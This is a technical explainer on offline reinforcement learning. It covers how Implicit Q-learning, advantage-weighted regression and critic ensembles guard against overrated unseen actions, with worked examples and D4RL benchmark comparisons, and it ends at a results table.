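# Implicit Q-learning and Critic Ensembles in Offline Reinforcement Learning: How They Guard Against Unseen Actions, and Where the Guard Fails

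## Why a policy trained on logged data drifts towards actions its critic overrates

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from a fixed record of past behaviour, without trying anything out while it learns. Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which can be dangerous or slow in medicine, driving or robotics. Records of what doctors, drivers and robots have already done, however, are often plentiful. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of treatment histories, which contain the symptoms, the treatments that physicians chose and what happened next. A program can learn from these histories without treating patients while it is only half-trained.

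A policy that only repeats the logged actions will do about as well as the logged behavior. To do better, it must sometimes act differently, and because the data doesn't show the results of those actions, it has to rely on the critic's estimates. Training tends to push the policy towards actions the critic overrates. Two families of methods guard against this in nearly opposite ways. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never scores an action outside the data during training. The ensemble methods SAC-N and EDAC do score such actions, using many critics at once and taking the lowest score.

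### States, actions, critic and actor

Reinforcement learning is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. At each step an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. For a walking robot, the state might be its joint angles and speeds, the action a set of motor torques, and the reward its forward velocity. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal is a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

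The logged data are a fixed set of transitions (s, a, r, s′). The behaviour policy is whatever produced them, whether a person, a program or a mixture of several. The simplest way to use the log is behaviour cloning (BC), which trains a network to reproduce the logged actions and ignores the rewards.

Improving on the log takes a critic, or Q-function: a network Q(s,a) that estimates the discounted future reward of taking action a in state s and following the policy from there on. A state's own value, V(s), is a reference level, usually the average of Q over the actions the policy would take there. The advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how far one action beats that level. To train the critic, the algorithm moves Q(s,a) towards a target:

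r + γQ(s′,a′)

Here a′ is the action the current policy would take in s′. The target includes the critic's own estimate for the next state, which is called bootstrapping. Thequantities s, a, r and s′ come from the log, but a′ comes from the policy and may be unlike anything in the log. Training shifts the actor, a second network that represents the policy, towards actions with high Q.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is the algorithm of this type on which SAC-N and EDAC build. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, added an entropy bonus to the reward. Entropy is the average of −log π(a|s), which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions and low when it concentrates on one. With a temperature α as the weight of the bonus, the target becomes

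r + γ[Q(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′)]

and the actor minimises the average of α log π(a|s) − Q(s,a) over its own actions. A large α keeps the policy random, and as α goes to zero the ordinary objective returns. SAC also trains two critics and uses the lower of their two scores, because picking the best-looking action biases values upwards. As designed, it alternates between acting in the environment and learning from a store of everything it has seen. Running it offline means filling the store with logged data and deleting the acting step.

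### How the overrating arises

That deletion is enough to break the algorithm on many datasets. The failure builds up in four steps.

1. The log does not determine the value of an action it lacks. Training corrects the critic only at logged pairs of state and action, and everywhere else the score is whatever the network happens to extrapolate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting mistake extrapolation error.
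2. The actor's training climbs towards the highest score. An unseen action with a score that is too low does little harm, since the actor leaves it alone. One with a score that is too high attracts the actor. This drift towards actions that score well only because the critic is wrong is critic exploitation.
3. The inflated score enters the target. Once the actor prefers an overrated a′ in s′, the critic learns too high a value for the logged action that led to s′, and the error spreads from actions the log lacks to actions it contains.
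4. No new experience corrects it. An online agent would try the overrated action, collect a poor reward and lower its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that online the error can even be useful, because it sends the agent to explore what it does not know.

A policy can drift towards overrated actions even if its critic is not optimistic on average. Suppose that in some state the log contains one action, which is worth 5 and which the critic scores correctly. Ten other actions are unseen and worth 0, and the critic's scores for them have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 7.7, and in about 82% of such states at least one unseen action outscores the good one. With a hundred unseen actions, the highest score would average about 12.5. This arithmetic is only a sketch,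 because real action spaces are continuous and neighbouring actions have correlated errors, but picking the highest score always biases the choice towards overrated actions.

Bootstrapping then compounds the error. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) showed in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* that the critic's total error after a round of updates is at most the new error from that round plus γ times the largest expected error at the next state from the round before. If every backup adds an excess of ε, the total is ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99. An excess of half a point per backup therefore grows to an overestimate of 50, ten times the true worth of the good action in the example. The new error may not stay at ε, however, because in a neural network rising targets also change the scores of actions missing from the log.

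Reweighting the log to emphasize the transitions the new policy would produce helps only where the log contains such transitions. Fujimoto and colleagues and *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) both note that no weighting can supply a state-action pair missing from the data.

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the failure on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with DDPG, an older actor-critic algorithm. In their most telling test, two agents ran the same algorithm on the same growing dataset, and differed only in that one of them was collecting the data. The agent that didn't collect data did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. In another test, an agent given a million transitions from an expert soon abandoned the expert's actions for ones that its critic overrated, and failed to learn. Kumar and colleagues saw the same failure with SAC on expert data from HalfCheetah,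 a simulated two-legged runner. The critic's values were enormous while the policy's actual returns were negative. A larger dataset did not fix the problem, even though the failure resembles overfitting.

### The D4RL benchmark and the size of the failure

Most evidence about offline methods comes from D4RL, a public collection of simulated tasks with fixed logs. A policy trains only on a task's log, then runs in the simulator for scoring. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) built D4RL because earlier tests relied almost entirely on data from partly trained reinforcement learning agents, which looks little like the data people collect in practice.

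In the locomotion tasks, Hopper, HalfCheetah and the two-legged Walker2d must move forward, and they receive a reward at every step. Each dataset is named for the source of its data. "Random" data come from an untrained policy, and "medium" data come from a policy whose training stopped early, at about a third of expert performance. "Medium-replay" contains all the data collected while training the medium policy, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert data.

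In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze, and the only reward is a 1 on arrival. In the logs, the robot walks between other places, so a good policy has to join pieces of different journeys. Fu and colleagues call this stitching. For example, if the log has one path from A to B and another from B to C, the policy should learn to get from A to C. A single route planner directed all the journeys, and *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that this gives the data narrow coverage, meaning they contain only a small part of the relevant states and actions.

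In the Adroit tasks, a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom twirls a pen, opens a door, hammers a nail or moves a ball. The "human" datasets contain 25 demonstrations per task. Half of the data in each "cloned" dataset comes from demonstrations, and the other half comes from a policy trained to imitate them.

D4RL reports a normalised score:

100 × (return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return)

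A random policy scores 0 and the reference expert 100, though a policy can score below 0 or above 100. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists Hopper's reference returns as −20.27 for the random policy and 3234.3 for the expert, so a score of 50 means a return of about 1,600. In AntMaze the references are 0 and 1, and the score is the percentage of runs that reach the goal.

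*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021), which introduced SAC-N and EDAC, tested SAC with no safeguard beyond its usual two critics. On this scale, SAC averaged 16.2 over 18 locomotion datasets, while behaviour cloning, which does not use rewards, averaged 49.9.

| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | Unmodified SAC |
|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 54.1 | 0.8 |
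| hopper-expert | 107.7 | 0.7 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 91.8 | −0.8 |
| halfcheetah-random | 2.2 | 29.7 |
| halfcheetah-full-replay | 62.9 | 86.8 |
| Average of all 18 | 49.9 | 16.2 |

A score of 0.8 on hopper-medium is practically the score of a policy that moves at random. SAC did worst on the expert data, where the log shows a narrow range of behaviour and almost all other actions are unseen. It beat behaviour cloning on five of the 18 datasets, and four of those five were random data or the full training history of an expert, both of which contain a wide range of actions. SAC can therefore learn from some logs, and its failure depends on how many actions the data leave unseen. Levine and colleagues likewise mention a robotic grasping system that learned well by plain Q-learning from about 500,000 logged attempts, though further practice still improved it considerably.

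### Four kinds of remedy

TD3+BC, from *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), constrains the policy by adding a behaviour-cloning term to the actor's objective, which penalises the actor in proportion to the squared distance between its action and the logged one. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) penalises the values of unseen actions by adding a term to the critic's loss that lowers the scores of actions a score-maximising policy would choose and raises those of logged actions. IQL learns only from logged actions and builds its targets without evaluating the critic on any others. SAC-N and EDAC penalise uncertainty by scoring each action with the lowest estimate from many separately initialised critics, on the theory that the critics will give different estimates for actions the data do not cover.

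Every restriction that guards against unseen actions also limits what the policy can learn. Kumar and colleagues proved a bound on how far a policy can fall short of the best one when training restricts it to a permitted set. One term of the bound grows as the set admits policies that stray from the data, and the other grows as the set excludes good policies. Levine and colleagues give the extreme example of a behaviour policy that picks actions uniformly at random. The log then covers every action, and an ordinary actor-critic algorithm can do very well, but a rule that kept the new policy's probabilities close to those of the log would leave it acting almost at random. Researchers continue to propose methods that aim for a better trade-off. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) still starts from the same diagnosis, that unseen actions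 inflate the targets and no fresh data corrects them.

### Unseen actions, unseen states and changed environments

The problem described so far concerns actions missing from the log in states that the log contains. Unseen states are a separate problem, which arises at deployment. Levine and colleagues explain that standard training never evaluates the actor or the critic at a state outside the log, because s and s′ both come from it. At deployment, the policy's own choices lead it to states the behaviour policy did not visit, where the actor's output is itself an extrapolation.

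A policy can still drift into unfamiliar states when every logged action it learns from is optimal. Levine and colleagues cite a result for a policy trained to imitate optimal actions, with an error rate of p per step in familiar states. Over a run of H steps, its expected number of mistakes can grow as H²p, because one mistake may lead to unfamiliar states where it keeps making them. If the learner could visit the states it reaches and obtain the right actions there, the expected number would grow as Hp. For a run of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 10 mistakes compared with 0.1. Preventing the critic from overrating unseen actions in logged states does not close that gap.

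A changed environment poses a different problem. If a motor wears out or the floor becomes slippery, a familiar action in a familiar state leads somewhere new. The log is then out of date, and a policy that stays close to it repeats actions that no longer suit the environment. Some policies cope anyway. Haarnoja and colleagues used SAC to train a small four-legged robot on flat ground for about two hours, through live practice rather than from a log. Without further training, it then walked up and down a slope, pushed through wooden blocks and stepped down stairs. They credit the entropy bonus, which made the robot practise with some randomness in its movements. They report no robot trials of a policy trained without the bonus, so it is hard to say how much of the robustness the bonus explains.

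## How IQL learns values without scoring unseen actions

Critic exploitation arises in training because the policy chooses a′, the next action in the target r + γQ(s′,a′). An obvious fix is to take a′ from the log instead. Logs usually record whole runs, so the entry after (s, a, r, s′) contains the action the behaviour policy took in s′. Researchers call the resulting target SARSA-style, after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. Training then uses Q-values only for actions in the data.

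The drawback is that the critic learns only the value of the behaviour policy. Squared-error training pulls Q(s,a) to the average of its targets, and averaging over logged next actions gives the value of continuing to follow that policy. If the log contains one excellent action from a state and nine useless ones, the state looks mediocre. "One-step" methods keep this critic and improve the policy once, at the end, by favouring the logged actions with the highest Q. But each Q-value is still the expected return from making one better choice and then going back to the behaviour policy.

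*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) keeps the logged actions but replaces the average of their values with a statistic weighted towards the best of them. IQL is called "implicit" because it approximates the maximum over actions that ordinary Q-learning computes directly.

### The expectile

The statistic is an expectile. To summarise a set of values x by a single number m, ordinary regression minimises the average of u², where u = x − m, and the answer is the mean. Expectile regression minimises the average of

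|τ − 1(u < 0)| u²

where 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. Values above m therefore have weight τ, and values below it have weight 1 − τ. At τ = 0.5 the weights are equal and m is the mean. At τ = 0.9 a value above m counts nine times as much as one equally far below, so m moves up.

Suppose that a state has three equally common logged actions, worth 0, 1 and 10. The expectile lies where the weighted distances above and below it balance:

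τ(10 − m) = (1 − τ)(m − 0) + (1 − τ)(m − 1)

Solving for m gives (1 + 9τ)/(2 − τ). *Convex-Hull-Neighborhood Smooth Dual Generalization* (2026) proves that the expectile equals the expected value under a reweighted behaviour policy that weights actions better than m by τ and worse ones by 1 − τ. The last column of the table gives that policy's probability of taking the best action.

| τ | Expectile of 0, 1 and 10 | Implied probability of the best action |
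|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.67 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 5.62 | 54% |
| 0.9 | 8.27 | 82% |
| 0.99 | 9.81 | 98% |

Reweighting cannot give probability to an action that the behaviour policy never takes, and it leaves rare actions fairly rare. If one logged action in a hundred is worth 10 and the rest are worth 0, the expectile is only 0.83 at τ = 0.9 and reaches 5 only at τ = 0.99. Unlike a true maximum, the expectile therefore depends on how often a good action appears in the log, not just on whether it appears.

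### Two losses and no actor

IQL trains two functions in alternation. The state value V(s) is an upper expectile of the critic's scores for the logged actions, and the critic bootstraps from V:

- V-loss: the average over logged (s, a) of |τ − 1(u < 0)| u², with u = Q(s,a) − V(s)
- Q-loss: the average over logged (s, a, r, s′) of (r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a))²

A simpler design would drop V and apply the expectile loss directly to the SARSA-style target. Kostrikov and colleagues rejected it because that target varies with both the behaviour policy's choice of action and the environment's random response, so an upper expectile over both would overvalue actions that occasionally have lucky outcomes. Suppose a risky action yields a reward of 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, while a safe action always yields 2. The risky action is worth 1 on average, but the 0.9-expectile of its rewards is 5,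 so it would look better than the safe one. With two losses, the squared error in the Q-loss first averages over the outcomes, which gives the risky action a value of 1. The V-loss then takes the expectile over actions, and V is 1.9 if both actions are equally common.

The alternation also passes the value of good choices back to earlier states, which one-step methods cannot do. For example, each state in a chain might have two equally common logged actions, one leading on towards a reward of 10 and the other to a dead end worth 0. The expectile of 0 and x is τx, so, ignoring the discount, each choice multiplies the value by τ. A state ten choices before the reward is therefore valued at 0.01 with τ = 0.5, 0.28 with τ = 0.7 and 3.49 with τ = 0.9, although its true value under the best choices is 10. A long task needs a higher τ than a short one to keep the estimated value at the start from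 shrinking towards zero.

Neither loss includes an actor. Kostrikov and colleagues extract a policy by weighted imitation of the logged actions, which the next section covers. This policy does not affect V or Q, so they can train it alongside the critic or afterward. This separation breaks the exploitation loop because no network is trained to find actions with inflated scores, and therefore no such action enters a target.

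IQL learns its values without training an actor, but *IDQL* (2023) reinterprets it as an actor-critic method whose value loss implies one, namely the behaviour policy multiplied by a weight (the reweighted policy in the table). This implied actor favours actions with high scores, so if the critic overrates a logged action, V rises too. But it can only choose among actions the behaviour policy takes, and at τ = 0.9 it can raise the odds of a better action against a worse one by at most a factor of nine. Like SAC, the practical algorithm uses the lower of two critics' scores, here in the V-loss, so IQL already includes a small amount of ensemble pessimism.

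### The limit as τ approaches 1

Kostrikov and colleagues proved that V approaches the best value available within the behaviour policy's support, meaning the actions it takes with positive probability:

lim V_τ(s) = max Q\*(s,a), as τ → 1, over actions with π_β(a|s) > 0

Here π_β is the behaviour policy, and Q\*(s,a) is the expected return from taking a and then making the best in-support choice at every later step. The proof shows that raising τ never lowers V in any state, and that V never exceeds the in-support maximum because it is a weighted average of in-support values. V must therefore converge as τ approaches 1, and a lemma on expectiles of bounded random variables shows that its limit is that maximum.

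The result assumes bounded values and exact solutions to both losses. The networks must be able to represent the right functions, training must find them, and the expectile must be taken over the behaviour policy's true action distribution rather than a finite sample.

The restriction to supported actions can also exclude nothing. If the behaviour policy adds normally distributed noise to its motor commands, every action has positive density. The theorem's limit is then the value of the best of all actions, although a log of a million transitions may contain nothing close to it. The theorem assumes unlimited data and does not bound the error from a particular log. Its limit also requires τ to approach 1, while practical runs use lower values. Kostrikov and colleagues set τ to 0.7 for locomotion and 0.9 for AntMaze.

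### One logged action per state

When states are joint angles and speeds, almost no state occurs twice, so the log usually has only one action per state. The expectile of a single number is that number for any τ. A V network flexible enough to fit every logged state separately would therefore set V(s) equal to Q(s,a) for that action, reducing IQL to the SARSA-style method it was designed to improve on.

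Generalisation prevents this. The V network fits a smooth surface through the scores of different actions in similar states, and a high τ lifts that surface towards the upper edge of the scores. Kostrikov and colleagues state that they rely on the network's capacity to generalise to estimate the value of the best available action. In continuous tasks, then, the "best logged action in this state" is usually an action from a neighbouring state that the network treats as interchangeable.

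That inference is sound where similar states have similar options, but it can fail at a boundary. Two positions in a maze may be a few centimetres apart on opposite sides of a wall. A V network that smooths across the wall would overvalue one position because of a route open only from the other, even though IQL had scored no unseen action.

The Q-loss averages out luck only if the log contains several outcomes for the same state-action pair, or for similar pairs across which the critic generalises. If the log contains just one lucky outcome and the critic fits it closely, Q(s,a) will be too high, and the expectile loss will give that value extra weight when fitting V(s).

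A high τ makes V more sensitive to such errors. Suppose all the actions around a state are equally good, and the critic's scores for them have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. The expectile overshoots the true value by 0.34σ at τ = 0.7, 0.86σ at 0.9 and 1.72σ at 0.99, and bootstrapping passes the excess on to earlier states. The same selection effect inflates the scores of unseen actions, but it is milder here because training keeps correcting the critic at logged pairs. A high τ also makes V harder to fit. At 0.99, a score above V weighs 99 times as much as one equally far below, so a few high scores largely determine the result. Kostrikov and colleagues acknowledge that the optimisation becomes more difficult, so they treat τ as a setting to tune. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes 0.7 as balancing exploitation of the best observed actions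 against the noise of a finite sample.

Experiments by other groups confirm that a higher expectile τ is not always better. Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, reimplemented IQL and found that a high expectile cut its total return on the locomotion tasks by 16.2%. *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (2023) added expectile regression to a weighted-imitation method for reaching goals, without IQL's separate V. This raised the average success rate on unfamiliar goals from 62.1% to 65.1%, and lowering τ improved results further. The paper conjectures that a smaller τ makes the ranking of different actions' advantages more accurate. This is plausible because weighted imitation depends on how much better some actions look than others, but the experiment didn't test it.

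IQL leaves unseen actions with whatever scores the network extrapolates, rather than lowering them. This is harmless during training because neither loss uses those scores. The safeguard would fail if someone used the finished critic to search for the best action.

### The 2021 results

Kostrikov and colleagues first compared IQL with a one-step method in a small U-shaped maze, with a reward of 10 at the goal and zero elsewhere. The log held one optimal trajectory and 99 trajectories of uniformly random actions. A quarter of all moves sent the agent to a random position, so the log also contained many lucky transitions. With the one-step method, values fell quickly with distance from the goal, and the policy was far from optimal. IQL at τ = 0.95 produced values close to the true optimum and a much better policy. The maze is a toy problem, but it isolates the mechanism well because good routes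 are rare in the log and both methods train on the same data.

AntMaze puts the same question at a larger scale, since its logs contain few or no near-optimal routes in the medium and large mazes.

| AntMaze dataset | One-step RL | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 64.3 | 74.0 | 87.5 |
| umaze-diverse | 60.7 | 84.0 | 62.2 |
| medium-play | 0.3 | 61.2 | 71.2 |
| medium-diverse | 0.0 | 53.7 | 70.0 |
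| large-play | 0.0 | 15.8 | 39.6 |
| large-diverse | 0.0 | 14.9 | 47.5 |
| Total | 125.3 | 303.6 | 378.0 |

One-step RL earned nearly all of its total score in the two small mazes and almost never reached the goal in the other four. This is what the chain of dead ends would suggest, because averaging over the old behaviour loses the reward over a long route. Kostrikov and colleagues also found that larger values of τ gave better AntMaze results. IQL's results were closer to those of CQL, which penalises the scores of unseen actions. CQL did clearly better on umaze-diverse, and IQL's lead was largest in the large mazes. Even there, IQL failed to reach the goal in more than half of its runs.

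On locomotion, IQL and CQL scored nearly the same, totalling 692.4 and 698.5 over nine datasets. One-step RL scored 684.6, and behaviour cloning on only the best tenth of the trajectories scored 666.2. These datasets contain many near-optimal trajectories, so a method can do well without stitching, and the locomotion scores are weak evidence of whether the expectile works. IQL trained faster, taking about 20 minutes for a million updates, compared with 80 for the same group's reimplementation of CQL.

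All the methods did poorly on the hand-manipulation tasks. IQL totalled 118.1 over eight Adroit datasets, against 104.5 for behaviour cloning and 93.6 for CQL, and all but 9.3 points of IQL's total came from the two pen-twirling datasets. Avoiding unseen actions was not enough for IQL to learn to open a door or move a ball.

### Replacing the single fixed τ

IQL applies one τ, set by the user, to every state throughout training. *PIQL* (Han, Afifi and Marot, 2026) ran IQL with τ at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 on ten D4RL datasets and found that scores on the same dataset varied considerably. *Learning While Deploying* (2026), which trains a fleet of robots while they work, keeps IQL's way of bootstrapping but models the whole distribution of values and replaces the expectile with a quantile of that distribution. In the example of 0, 1 and 10, a quantile jumps from 1 to 10 as τ passes two thirds, while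 the expectile rises smoothly. Kostrikov and colleagues had also tried quantile regression and found that expectiles worked somewhat better.

PIQL computes τ from the distance between the learned policy and the data. It first trains a second network to imitate the behaviour policy. For each batch of logged actions, this network and the actor each produce a list of probability densities, one per action. PIQL treats the lists as vectors and projects the behaviour vector onto the actor's:

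τ_proj(a|s) = [(π_β · π_φ) / ‖π_φ‖²] π_φ(a|s)

where π_φ is the actor. The idea is to be optimistic when the actor is close to the data and cautious when it strays. Separate values for each action made training unstable, so in practice PIQL averages τ over the batch and clips the result to between 0.5 and 1. The result adapts over time but not from state to state. On AntMaze and Kitchen, a set of tasks in which a simulated arm handles household objects, it rose during training and stayed between about 0.74 and 0.92. That range includes the 0.9 which Kostrikov and colleagues had picked by hand for AntMaze.

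With this change the actor influences the critic again, but only through a single number per batch, which cannot put an unseen action into a target. Han and colleagues see this influence as an advantage. They call IQL "essentially" a one-step method because every action in its losses comes from the behaviour policy, whereas Kostrikov and colleagues call it multi-step because improved values propagate through many updates. Both descriptions are accurate about different aspects of IQL, but the one-step label is misleading about performance, because IQL scored three times as much as the one-step method on AntMaze.

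PIQL's totals were higher than those published for IQL in all three groups of tasks: 500.0 against 378.0 on AntMaze, 738.9 against 692.4 on locomotion and 209.5 against 159.8 on Kitchen. It is unknown how much of this gain comes from the adaptive τ, because PIQL also trains the actor with more weight on logged actions it already favours, and the only ablation varies the batch size. The gain was also uneven, and on large-diverse, one of the two hardest mazes, PIQL scored 50.0 and IQL 47.5, a difference much smaller than PIQL's standard deviation of 10.

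PIQL comes with a proof that its Q-values never fall from one iteration to the next, provided that the critic is exact and τ never decreases. One step of the proof, as Han and colleagues present it, relies on the fact that a higher τ gives higher values by itself. Part of any rise in the Q-values can therefore come from growing optimism, with no change in the policy's actual return.

*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) varies τ from state to state. It trains several V networks and measures how much their estimates for a state differ, assuming that they differ most where data are thin. To judge whether a disagreement is large, UNIQ compares it with the 90th-percentile error of V on transitions from a held-out fifth of the log. This borrows from conformal prediction, which sets error thresholds from held-out data, but Upadhyay notes that the 90th-percentile error only rescales the disagreement and guarantees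 nothing about an individual state. In most tasks, τ is close to 0.9 where the networks agree, 0.7 where their disagreement equals the 90th-percentile error, and close to 0.5 where it is much larger. UNIQ also subtracts κ times the disagreement from the value in the critic's target.

UNIQ averaged 85.2 over three seeds on the nine locomotion datasets, compared with 81.6 for IQL. The scores are not fully comparable, because the results table labels UNIQ's as "on best", which suggests the best checkpoint of each run, and takes IQL's from published reports. UNIQ has no AntMaze results, so it is untested on the tasks where the choice of τ matters most.

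The ablations, on four datasets with one seed, give little support to the adaptive τ. The full method averaged 59.4, while a version with a single network per expectile, where τ stays constant because there is no disagreement to measure, averaged 59.1. Upadhyay reports 49.1 for another fixed-τ version, but that version used κ = 1 on every task, while the full method used a κ chosen per task. With κ = 1 for both, the adaptive version averaged about 48, slightly below the fixed one. On hopper-medium-replay, the full method scored 59.3 in the ablation and 101.6 in the main results, so differences of a few points between single runs mean little. The main text and the appendix also differ on where the adaptive τ enters the losses. Choosing κ per task also brings back the hand-tuning that an adaptive τ was supposed to remove.

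## How IQL turns values into a policy by weighted imitation

IQL needs a separate step to turn Q and V into a policy. Searching for the action with the highest Q would bring back critic exploitation. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore train the policy by advantage-weighted regression (AWR), a form of behaviour cloning that gives each logged action its own weight. The policy maximises the average, over the log, of

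exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s))) × log π(a|s)

At β = 0 every weight is 1, which is plain behaviour cloning. A larger β puts more of the weight on the logged actions with the highest advantages. Like the losses for Q and V, the policy loss uses the critic's scores only for logged actions.

### Deriving the exponential weight

*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) derives the exponential weight by looking for the policy π that improves most on the behaviour policy π_β while staying close to it. (The subscript β is a label, not the inverse temperature.) The paper measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log[π(a|s)/π_β(a|s)] over the new policy's actions. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and infinite if the new policy gives probability to an action that the behaviour policy never takes.

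For a single state with a list of possible actions, the derivation runs as follows.

1. Maximise Σ π(a|s)A(s,a), the new policy's average advantage, subject to a KL divergence of at most ε.
2. Replace the limit with a price λ per unit of divergence, and maximise Σ π(a|s)A(s,a) − λ Σ π(a|s) log[π(a|s)/π_β(a|s)].
3. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so A(s,a) − λ log[π(a|s)/π_β(a|s)] has the same value for every action. Solving for π gives π\*(a|s) = π_β(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/λ) / Z(s), where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1.
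4. Fit a network π to π\* by minimising the KL divergence from π\* to π. This means maximising the average of log π(a|s) under π\*, which equals the average over logged actions with weights exp(A(s,a)/λ)/Z(s).

The practical loss drops Z(s), and IQL's β is 1/λ. Peng and colleagues use β for λ itself, so increasing β keeps the policy closer to the data in their paper but makes it greedier in IQL.

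If step 4 kept Z(s), subtracting V(s) from every score in a state would change nothing, because the normalisation would cancel it. Without Z(s), the subtraction keeps states with high values from dominating the fit, and Peng and colleagues found it crucial in their experiments. The limit on divergence also matters, because the objective averages over states from the log rather than the states the new policy will visit, and this approximation is good only while the two policies are close.

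IQL measures an action's advantage relative to an upper expectile, whereas Peng and colleagues measure it relative to the behaviour policy's average. In the earlier example of three logged actions with values 0, 1 and 10, V is 8.27 at τ = 0.9, so only the best action has a positive advantage.

### The weights in use

Kostrikov and colleagues set β to 3 for locomotion, 10 for AntMaze and 0.5 for Kitchen and Adroit, and they cap every weight at 100.

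| Advantage | Weight at β = 0.5 | Weight at β = 3 | Weight at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +0.5 | 1.28 | 4.48 | 100 (uncapped: 148) |
| +1 | 1.65 | 20.1 | 100 (uncapped: 22,026) |
| +2 | 2.72 | 100 (uncapped: 403) | 100 (uncapped: 485 million) |
| Advantage at which the cap binds | 9.21 | 1.54 | 0.46 |

At β = 3, a logged action with an advantage of +1 has as much weight as about 400 actions with an advantage of −1. The cap gives every action with an advantage above 1.54 the same weight. These numbers depend on the units of reward, since multiplying every reward by ten changes the uncapped weights in the same way as multiplying β by ten. Kostrikov and colleagues rescale the locomotion rewards by the gap between the highest and lowest trajectory returns in each dataset, and β = 3 makes sense only on that scale.

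This weighting prevents the usual form of exploitation, because an unseen action has no term in the sum and an inflated score therefore cannot make the policy favor it. An inflated score can still make the policy favor a logged action. At β = 3, an error of +1 multiplies the action's weight by about 20, though the cap on weights limits the effect. If one logged action in a thousand has the maximum weight of 100 and the rest have an advantage of zero, the reweighted policy takes that action about 9% of the time.

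### Averages of good actions

All of this holds for the exact solution π\*, which gives no probability to actions outside the behaviour policy's support. Step 4 replaces π\* with a network that may be unable to represent it. Kostrikov and colleagues use a Gaussian policy with a state-dependent mean and the same spread in every state. The best-fitting mean in a state is the weighted average of the logged actions there.

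Suppose a robot must steer round an obstacle, and the log contains −1 (left) and +1 (right) equally often and with equal advantages. The best-fitting Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its most probable action is 0 (straight ahead), which does not appear in the log. This mistake comes from the Gaussian fit, and it occurs even if the critic scores −1 and +1 perfectly.

A larger β helps only if one side has a higher estimated advantage than the other. If the advantages differ by d and neither weight reaches the cap, the mean is tanh(βd/2). At β = 3, the mean is 0.91 when d = 1 but only 0.29 when d = 0.2. If the advantages are equal, the mean is 0 at any β.

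The fitted policy can take actions outside the support because steps 1 and 4 measure divergence in opposite directions. The constraint in step 1 forbids any such action. The fit in step 4 measures divergence from π\* to the network, which heavily penalises missing an action that π\* takes but puts little penalty on adding actions that π\* never takes. When π\* has two modes, or clusters of actions, a Gaussian fitted this way is mode-covering, meaning that it stretches over both modes and the gap between them.

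The mean stays within the convex hull of the logged actions, the set of all their weighted averages. But the hull of −1 and +1 includes everything in between, so the mean can be an action that isn't in the data. Actions sampled from this Gaussian also fall outside the hull about 32% of the time.

*IDQL* shows the failure on a one-step problem with three separate clusters of actions in two dimensions. A Gaussian fitted by AWR misrepresented the policy implied by the 0.9-expectile at every inverse temperature tested. Chen, Zhu and Ji (2026), in *ISEP*, put 90% of the logged actions around a mediocre option and 10% around the best one, and the Gaussian placed probability in the low-reward region between them. Both are toy problems built to have separate modes. A log from a single Gaussian policy has only one mode in each state, so the failure is mainly a risk with mixed logs and human demonstrations.

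### AWR against a policy gradient

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, tested how much the extraction step matters by training different policies from the same critics. Their 15,488 runs covered eight environments and varied the amount of data for the critic and for the policy separately. The main alternative to AWR was DDPG+BC, which uses the same kind of actor objective as TD3+BC. It maximises the average of

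Q(s, μ(s)) + c log π(a|s)

where μ(s) is the policy's mean action and c sets the strength of the cloning term. The gradient of Q shows in which direction to move μ(s) to raise its score, and the cloning term pulls it back towards the logged action a. A further alternative draws several actions from a cloned policy and takes the one with the highest Q. The scores below are averages over all the data amounts, with an IQL critic throughout, and they are comparable only within a row.

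| Task | AWR | DDPG+BC | Best of several sampled actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| exorl-walker | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| exorl-cheetah | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| gc-antmaze-large | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| antmaze-large | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| kitchen | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| d4rl-walker2d | 73 | 81 | 68 |
| d4rl-hopper | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| gc-roboverse | 23 | 20 | 14 |

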